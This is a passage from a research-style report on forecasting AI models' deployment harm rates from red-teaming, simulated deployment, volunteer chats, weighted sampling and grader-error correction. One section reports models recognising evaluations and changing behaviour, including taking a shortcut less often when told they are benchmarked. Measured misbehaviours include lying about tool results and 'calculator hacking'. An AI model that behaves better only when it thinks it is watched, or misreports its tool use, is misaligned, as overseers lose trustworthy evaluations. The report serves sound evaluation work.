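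Gaikwad also describes a problem beyond positivity, which is that the developer's list of harms may be incomplete. A grader with no category for a local slur or a regional political threat would mark the response as harmless even if the test included the right prompt, and weighting can't recover a harm the grader never recorded. Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. The devices missed dangerously low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and doctors used them for decades before this became widely known.

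Developers could fix such gaps after release, as users report problems. Gaikwad agrees that this helps but notes that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so the same harms may go unreported.

### One failure is enough to prove a possibility

Red-teaming is much better at discovering failures than at estimating how common they are. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a colleague gets the same result from the same prompt, the model can do it. That conclusion doesn't depend on weights or target traffic. In Kaur's terms, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report such a failure in a model incapable of it. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. Finding no failure barely changes the odds, because testing would probably have missed a rare failure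 anyway.

For severe harms, a developer may have enough reason to act without knowing the rate. The rate before release is also a poor guide, because attackers share what works. Suppose attacks make up 0.5% of traffic, and a jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time appears in 1% of them. It adds 0.0045 percentage points to the deployment rate. If it spreads to half of all attacks, it adds 0.23 points, almost as much as the whole rate in the example, but an estimate weighted by last month's traffic would still include only the 0.0045.

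Discovery also depends less on having a representative group of testers. A red team unlike the user base can still find a serious flaw, and an unusual tester may be more likely to find one that the developer hadn't thought of. Gaikwad suggests measuring discovery separately, by how quickly evaluators find kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Automated attackers are faster at searching a fixed list, but Gaikwad doubts that they will find harms it leaves out.

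The number of failures found is not a harm rate, even when divided by the number of queries. The main measure in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, which adjusts for some systems having received more queries than others. It shows how hard a defence is for those attackers to break, but multiplying it by the volume of traffic would not predict how many jailbreaks will happen after release. To predict that, the developer would have to search an earlier model's traffic for prompts like the ones that worked, count them, and run them on the new model.

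## How well do past users and volunteers predict actual deployment rates?

A developer that has traffic from an earlier model can run the new model on it, so it doesn't need red-team prompts as a substitute. OpenAI has forecast deployment rates for three releases this way and compared the forecasts with the actual rates. The comparison also shows how much of the error came from changes in the mix of conversations, the only part that weighting could correct.

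### Regenerating the last reply

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and deleted everything after each one. The new model then wrote the next reply. A grader, also a language model, checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The share of replies the grader flagged was the forecast, and after release they ran the same grader on the new model's real traffic.

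The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The test conversations were a random sample of the earlier traffic, so each had a weight of 1 and the variance multiplier was 1.

However, the sample included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The observed rates came from the same filtered traffic, so comparing the forecasts with them can't reveal any error caused by the filter. For example, if people who refuse to share their data talk more about self-harm, a forecast could match the observed rate and still be too low for the product as a whole.

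### How close the forecasts came

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The simulation used conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
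| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in three releases), the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and knowing which ones are common is enough to produce much of it. Halving every forecast would also leave the correlation unchanged.

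The GPT-5.4 forecasts were mostly too low for disallowed content. Eight of the 11 were below the observed rate and two were above it. The 11 forecasts add up to 222 per 100,000 replies, compared with 312 observed, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated this kind of harm by 29%. GPT-5.2's rates add up to 242, which is slightly closer.

Simulation predicted whether a harm would become more or less common better than OpenAI's challenging prompts did. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). However, three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9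 out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 out of 10. Across all 20 behaviours, including those the challenging prompts don't cover, simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat this, and it didn't. They scored a forecast rate p against K marked replies out of N with

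score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. Simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that large changes matter most. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, and selecting the cases where they did guarantees that the no-change forecast was off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one.

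The average score also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Compared with the other forecast, simulation did worst on fabricated facts, but it did better by almost as much on lying about tools, which had become three times as common. The two forecasts did about equally well on the 11 kinds of disallowed content. An early version of the analysis made simulation look better because a transcription error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers corrected the error after seeing the results, which raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

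### Converting difficult prompts into a rate

The challenging prompts overstate harm several hundredfold, so Williams and colleagues had to convert their results before comparing them with production rates. For each kind of harm, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β.

For harassment, the three earlier models failed on 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the prompts, and their production rates were 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000. Fitting the equation to these rates gives an α of about 0.43, so doubling the failure rate on the prompts corresponds to a 35% higher rate in production. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the prompts, so the equation predicts a production rate of 47.6 per 100,000, compared with an observed rate of 63.4.

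This is an alternative to weighting that needs no covariates. It can even use prompts that a developer chose because a model had failed on them, a form of selection that weighting can't correct. It assumes that the past relationship between results on the prompts and results in production will hold for the next model, rather than assuming exchangeability.

Three models are too few to establish that relationship. For violent wrongdoing, α is estimated at about −0.6, so a model that fails on more prompts gets a lower forecast. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts, and its forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Simulation scored better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

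A developer could skip the fit and multiply the old model's production rate by the ratio of the two models' failure rates. This works well for harassment, where it gives 62 per 100,000. But both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed on some prompts in seven categories, and the ratio method is closer to the actual rate than assuming no change in only two of them, harassment and hate. A ratio measured on prompts selected for failure evidently doesn't predict the change in ordinary traffic well.

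### Where the errors came from

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's users, or because the simulation doesn't run the model in the way the product does. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

simulated on old traffic / observed = (simulated on old traffic / simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic / observed).

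In the first ratio on the right, the model and the simulator are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment, so any difference beyond chance comes from the system around the model. The two errors can partly cancel, for example if the old conversations make a harm look too common and the simulator makes it look too rare.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulator and the product. If the two had matched perfectly, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The actual maximum was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain this gap, since in 200,000 conversations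 the forecast represents three or four cases and the observed rate about 70. The mismatch between simulator and product must therefore account for a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. In the terms used earlier, consistency failed, and weighting can't repair that.

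The other part of the error would also have been hard to correct by weighting, which needs a target. Before release, the developer's best estimate of the new model's traffic is the old model's traffic, so there is nothing better to weight it towards. Timing is one exception. Harm rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although some of the weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using only the most recent conversations.

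Dropping older conversations gives them a weight of zero, which reduces precision like any other weighting. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations cover about seven weeks, and keeping only the last two would multiply the variance by about 3.6. By the break-even rule, with the 73 or so harassing replies in the simulation, this is worthwhile only if the older weeks bias the rate by more than about 19%. For self-harm, with about 11 replies, the bias would have to exceed 49%. OpenAI can avoid the trade-off by sampling more conversations from recent weeks, but a developer with little traffic doesn't have enough recent conversations to do this.

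Agents are harder to simulate because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. OpenAI tried replacing the real tools with another language model that imitated their output, using about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with a coding agent. When the imitator had no extra resources, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only network connections, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

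### Volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. Like beta testers, these users were volunteers, and their conversations were two to three years old by the time of the test.

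The researchers took 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. Forecasts of misbehavior rates based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

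*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports no weighting of the WildChat conversations to match current traffic. The 2.44 is therefore the error of an unweighted volunteer sample, and we can't tell from it how much of that error weighting would remove. A rough calculation suggests that some weighting would have added little variance. The paper reports that about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. If longer conversations make up 60% of current traffic instead of 33%, weighting for length would give F = 1.33 and reduce the effective sample size from 100,000 to about 75,000. At GPT-5.4's observed rates, that would be worthwhile for harassment if ignoring length biased the rate by more than 7%, and for self-harm if it did so by more than 30%.

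Weighting would help much less with agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools and works through many steps. Sheahan and Carroll, who ran the WildChat test on five OpenAI models, identify six kinds of misbehaviour as most connected to such tasks, including fabricating facts and lying about tools. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include those six. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, with a few enormous errors raising the larger one.

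WildChat contains few tool-heavy conversations. If tool-heavy tasks made up 20% of current traffic and 0.1% of WildChat, 100 conversations would have to represent a fifth of the traffic. F would be about 41, and the effective sample size would fall to about 2,500. Many current tools didn't exist in 2023, so WildChat has no conversations to weight for some tasks, and positivity fails.

WildChat did better on ordinary chat, and it could reveal problems that its original conversations didn't contain. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in deployment, even though the behavior first appeared with that model. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category by their rates on WildChat and in production, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. An outside evaluator could use results like these to decide which failures to investigate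 first, but 95% of the forecasts were only within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. With errors that large, a developer who estimates a harm rate of 0.29% can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 0.5%.

### When the model recognises the test

A test can have the right mix of conversations and still give the wrong rate if the model notices it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could have noticed by showing a fresh copy of the model finished conversations and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would oversee or judge its work.

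| | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. The fresh copy judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be evaluations, a slightly lower share than for real ones. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In conventional tests, it mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

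Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, because the tests were different and considering the possibility is weaker than stating it as a fact. It also doesn't show that the model behaved differently.

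How much behaviour changes, and in which direction, is less clear. A model that notices a test will presumably behave better in it, so the test will understate harm. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and calls the small experiment tentative. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

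OpenAI researchers found the opposite for agents working on long tasks. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in production. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between test and production was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would respect in real use.

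A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for test recognition. If peralice's result held for a whole test, the measured rate would be about a fifth of the true one, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some tests overstate harm. Anthropic's own figures don't show whether tests of its models overstate or understate harm. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of what the model would otherwise have done.

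When nearly every test conversation looks like a test, weighting for recognition would put about 95% of the weight on the few that don't, because 95% of real traffic doesn't look like a test either. If 1% of the test conversations passed as real, F would be about 90.

### The first users of a new model

Early users of a new product often differ from later ones in ways that are hard to record. The best-known evidence comes from Opower, a company that worked with electricity utilities to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Its 111 randomised trials covered 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used detailed household data from the first 10 sites to predict the energy savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

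This was partly because utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save. Household data can help correct for energy use, which is on record. They help less with environmental attitudes, because these vary between sites, and ten sites that all chose to join early give a researcher little variation from which to estimate the effect of attitudes.

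Some AI models are likewise open only to selected users. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, is the same model with stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.

If Anthropic wanted to use Mythos 5.1's traffic to estimate Fable 5.1's harm rate, it could weight for topic, since vetted organisations probably ask about security far more often than the public does. But the safeguards would also change what happens in those conversations, so consistency would fail on the topics that most need weighting. Vetting is also meant to keep out the people most likely to misuse the model, and if it works, the limited release contains almost no one who resembles them.

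Even ordinary use is harder to estimate from a limited release than you would expect from the number of conversations. Suppose 20 organisations each contribute 500 conversations, and the correlation between results within an organisation is only 0.01. The correction for red-teamers who reuse their ideas applies here too. The variance is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, times what it would be if the conversations were independent, so the 10,000 conversations give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones. Weighting by industry makes this worse. If only one of the 20 organisations is a hospital, the estimate for all health-care users depends on how that hospital's staff happen to use the model.

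Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from one week to three weeks after its release. Skipping the first week makes their observed rates more typical of ordinary use, but it also means their results don't show how well simulation predicts the harm rate among a model's first users.

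## How should a test be sampled so that weights stay small?

A developer that draws test conversations at random from its traffic, with probabilities it chose, knows how likely each one was to be included. If it weights a beta test instead, it has to work out afterwards why each conversation ended up in the test. To sample from its traffic, it can take logged conversations with an earlier model, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations, and have the new model write the replies. If it draws 1 in 20 of the sensitive conversations and 1 in 100 of the others, each sensitive conversation in the test stands for 20 and each of the others for 100.

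These weights are right on average, however else the conversations differ. In the earlier example of hidden intent, the beta test had too many people probing the model, and adjusting for topic couldn't correct for them. A random draw from sensitive traffic would contain about the right share of probes without anyone identifying them. The random draw ensures exchangeability, and positivity holds as long as every conversation has some chance of being drawn. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased however the tester divides the pool into strata (groups such as topics), as long as the tester draws at random within each stratum and takes at least one item from each.

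Weighting by known selection probabilities corrects only for the selection that the developer controls, not for people who decline an invitation, traffic that changes after release, or a simulator that behaves differently from the product.

### The best split between topics

A tester who controls the sampling can also choose how many conversations to draw from each stratum. By the earlier variance formula, stratum x contributes p_T(x)²S_x²/n_x, where S_x = √(h(x)[1 − h(x)]) is the standard deviation of a single outcome. One more conversation in that stratum lowers the variance by about p_T(x)²S_x²/n_x². If this saving were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a conversation there would help, so at the best allocation the saving is equal everywhere. That requires

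n_x = n × p_T(x)S_x / Σ p_T(x)S_x,

which makes the variance [Σ p_T(x)S_x]²/n. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

In the running example, traffic share times standard deviation is 0.1 × 0.140 = 0.0140 for sensitive topics and 0.9 × 0.0316 = 0.0284 for everything else. Sampling in proportion to these products puts about 33% of the sample on sensitive topics and gives weights of 0.30 for sensitive topics and 1.34 for everything else. For rare harms, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the harm rate, so conversations that are 20 times as likely to cause harm should be only about 4.5 times as likely to enter the test.

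| Share of 10,000 conversations on sensitive topics | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.143 points |
| 10%, as in the traffic | 0.053 |
| 33%, the best allocation | 0.042 |
| 40%, as in the beta test | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.091 |

A simple random sample of the traffic has a standard error of 0.054 points and would need about 16,000 conversations to match the best allocation. Sensitive conversations make up 40% of the beta test, which is close to ideal, so after weighting, their excess reduces precision by almost nothing.

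The allocation doesn't have to be exact. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives the variance under any allocation, relative to the best one, as Σ a*²/a, where a* is a stratum's ideal share of the sample and a is its actual share. For the beta test, this ratio is 1.02. If the developer overestimated the harm rate on sensitive topics fourfold, it would put 49% of the sample there and increase the variance by only 10%.

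This tolerance matters because nobody knows the harm rates in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates the standard deviations from a pilot of ten items per stratum, which works for common errors but not for rare harms. In the running example, there is an 81% chance that neither pilot would contain a harmful response. The two strata would then seem equally risky, and the method would split the remaining sample roughly in proportion to traffic. The previous model's harm rates are a better guide to how to split the sample.

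Liu and colleagues use a smaller model to predict which test questions will be hard for a larger one, and allocate human labels accordingly. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. They also tried giving each question its own sampling probability and weight, but this did no better than uniform sampling because a few questions that the small model wrongly rated as easy got very large weights. Their tests measured accuracy on exam-style questions, and their formula keeps the sampling rates of any two strata within a factor of about 1.7. The running example needs rates that differ by a factor of 4.4, so the saving there is larger.

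Attacks made up 95% of the 2,000 prompts in the earlier red-team sample. The rule gives the best allocation for estimating the overall deployment rate, which would reduce that share to 4.4% and cut the standard error from 0.43 points to 0.10.

### How Pinterest measures rare violations

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used known sampling probabilities in daily production for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Existing safety models give every item a risk score s. The system then draws items with probability proportional to

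views^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant ε keeps low-scoring items from dropping out altogether. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one by its views divided by its sampling probability. In production both exponents are 1, so the views cancel and an item's weight is simply proportional to 1/(s + ε). The risk score decides which items are likely to get a label but never serves as the label.

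| Policy area | Violations found, relative to sampling by views alone | Typical labels per day | Smallest detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Labelling with a language model instead of human reviewers was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential.

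More violations in the sample don't always mean a better estimate. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as using 3.4 times as many labels would. Raising γ to 4 increased the share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was at γ = 1. A few low-scoring items had very large weights, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the number of labels. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

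In simulations where the risk score had gone stale, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate. This is a major advantage over weights estimated afterwards, which can bias the result if the model of selection is bad.

A chat-model developer could score logged conversations in the same way before having a new model answer them. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 produced about 11 harmful replies on self-harm from 200,000 conversations. If sampling by risk score raised the yield sixfold, 200,000 conversations would produce about 66, although their unequal weights would make the estimate less precise than 66 from a random sample would. The score would reflect where earlier models failed. If the new model failed in conversations with low scores, the estimate would still be right on average, but noisy.

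Pinterest also reuses its labels. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) calculate the violation rate in each band of risk scores once, then apply those rates to the mix of scores in about 100 product experiments a day. In roughly 300 audits, the method's 95% interval contained the directly labelled estimate 92% of the time. A developer can't reuse harm rates this way for a new model, because the model writes new replies, whereas the content on Pinterest stays the same between experiments.

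### Rare replies and very large deployments

Known weights can also help estimate how often a model's randomly varying replies to a given query are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* draws replies from a less safe version of the model, then weights each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered version's. Both probabilities can be calculated, so the weights are known. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling with that many would usually find no harmful reply.

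This saving applies to one query at a time. Rewording a query can change its probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. How much the method would help estimate a deployment rate depends on how harm is distributed across queries. Suppose one in ten sensitive queries has a 20% chance of a harmful reply and the rest have no chance of one. Knowing each query's probability exactly would remove 82% of the variance on sensitive topics. If instead one in fifty always produced a harmful reply and the rest never did, it would remove none, because a single reply already shows which kind of query it is.

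Jones and colleagues try to forecast harms that are too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the harmful output, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the extended line, −log p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, which gives a p of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

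Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 test queries for 90,000 queries, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual worst probability. Forecasts of how often a query would exceed a given probability were typically off by a factor of six or seven. These forecasts are useful warnings about scale but too rough to tell a harm rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is roughly true of a random draw from recent traffic. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the method usually predicts too much harm, but it can predict too little if the test misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails. Deliberately sampling every known rare kind of query reduces that risk, provided the forecast accounts for the sampling weights.

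### How much traffic is enough?

A developer that tests on volunteers still needs a sample of traffic to find out how common each topic is. Colnet and colleagues show in their Corollary 2 how the precision of the result depends on both samples. Applied to a harm rate, their large-sample formula is

variance ≈ V/n + U/m,

where V is the variance per test conversation after weighting and U is the variance of h(x) across the traffic. In the running example, V is 0.00184 and U is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.001)², or 0.0000325.

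| Traffic conversations, m | Standard error with 10,000 test conversations | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 points | 0.059 points |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.043 | 0.014 |

With only 100 traffic conversations, making the test ten times as large barely improves the estimate, because the developer doesn't know the topic shares well enough. With 10,000 test conversations and 10,000 traffic conversations, more traffic would make almost no difference.

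The best ratio of traffic to test conversations also depends on their costs. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when m/n = √[(U/V) × (c_n/c_m)], where c_n and c_m are the costs of one test conversation and one traffic conversation. If running and grading a test conversation costs 100 times as much as labelling the topic of a logged one, the developer should label about 1.3 traffic conversations for each test conversation.

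Estimating the share of rare but dangerous kinds of conversation requires a much larger sample of traffic. In the red-team example, attacks are 0.5% of traffic and have a harm rate of 20%. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five attacks, and uncertainty about their share alone would add an error of 0.044 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. With 100,000 conversations, that error would fall to 0.004 points.

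### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The harm rates in these examples are the rates that one fixed grader would find. A developer who wants to know what human experts would find has to correct for the grader's mistakes. The grader's sensitivity is the true positive rate from earlier, and its specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

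corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader has a specificity of 99.5%, as in the earlier example, but a sensitivity of 90%. With a true rate of 0.29%, the measured rate is 0.76%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. The correction gives (0.76% − 0.5%)/0.895, or 0.29%.

The difficulty is that the developer has to know the specificity very accurately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

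[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + h² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²,

where p is the measured rate, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people have checked to estimate them. With a random sample of 10,000 conversations, false flags alone raise the standard error from 0.054 points to 0.097, even if the developer knows the specificity exactly. If it has estimated the specificity from 1,000 harmless replies, the standard error is 0.27 points, nearly as large as the rate. With 10,000 it is 0.12. The sensitivity matters much less, and 100 harmful replies are plenty. The best split in this example is about 80 harmless replies for each harmful one.

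Having people check the test's flags is usually better. In the example, the grader flags about 76 of the 10,000 replies. Reviewing all of those and a random 1,000 of the rest takes about as much work as the correction, but the standard error is about 0.07 points instead of 0.27. This is stratified sampling again, with the replies stratified by the grader's verdict. The 1,000 unflagged replies will probably include none of the harmful ones that the grader missed, so the estimate will usually be about 0.03 points too low.

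Some graders are too inaccurate for any correction to work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model with a specificity of 96.8% to judge whether pairs of review comments are similar, and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. That is reasonable for a common outcome, but a grader like this couldn't measure a harm rate of 0.29%. Correction can also fail when a grader misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies AI agents that handle customer transactions, using an automated grader that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one set of conversations the grader flagged nothing, so the correction had nothing to scale up.

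A correction measured on one model may also be wrong for the next. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.29%, but the new one translates more hateful text on request, and the grader wrongly flags 0.7% of its harmless replies instead of 0.5%. Correcting the new model's rate with the old model's specificity would give 0.51%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with biology questions, where using the same correction for two models produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Dobi and colleagues check their grader on a random part of each day's sample, so the error rates apply to the same content as the estimate. They report the uncorrected rate unless false flags reach about a tenth of it.

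### A protocol for a beta test

A developer with an existing product can reserve some beta-test places for users picked at random, whose selection probabilities are then known. For example, these users might provide 3,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and volunteers the rest.

The random places limit the weights because they make every kind of conversation at least 0.3 times as common in the combined test as in the traffic. No weight can therefore exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however unusual the volunteers are. The variance multiplier equals the average weight across the traffic, so it can't exceed 3.3 either. With the three irrelevant covariates from earlier, the multiplier falls from 34.3 to 2.5, and the standard error after adjusting for topic and all three covariates falls from 0.251 points to 0.078. Adjusting for topic alone would give a standard error of 0.042 points, because the random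 users bring the share of sensitive conversations down from 40% to 31%, close to the ideal.

Before sending any invitations, the developer should write down the covariates it will adjust for, such as topic, language and role-play, and freeze the grader's instructions. It should also decide then which estimate will be the main one, and treat any other adjustment as a check.

The developer should then choose among the volunteers by lottery and log every applicant's probability of being invited, even for those who decline. A lottery with known probabilities makes the chosen volunteers representative of everyone who applied, but not of everyone who will use the model. The developer can favour some groups, such as speakers of a language in which earlier models did badly, as long as every eligible applicant has some chance of being invited.

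The main weakness of random invitations is that users can refuse them. If only a fifth accept, the people filling the random places are no longer a random sample, and the limit of 3.3 no longer holds for the whole traffic. The developer can still compare the past conversations of users who declined with those of users who accepted, and weight for the difference. Sending a random 0.1% of ordinary conversations to the new model would avoid refusals, but it would expose people who never agreed to test it, which is hard to justify before the model has passed other safety tests.

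For the same total number of conversations, many users with a few conversations each give a more precise estimate than a few heavy users, because one person's conversations tend to go wrong in similar ways. If the correlation between one person's conversations is 0.05, the variance is 1.45 times as large with 10 conversations per person as with one, and almost 6 times as large with 100. If the developer grades only 10 of a person's 50 conversations, it should pick them at random and multiply each one's weight by five, or heavy users will count for too little.

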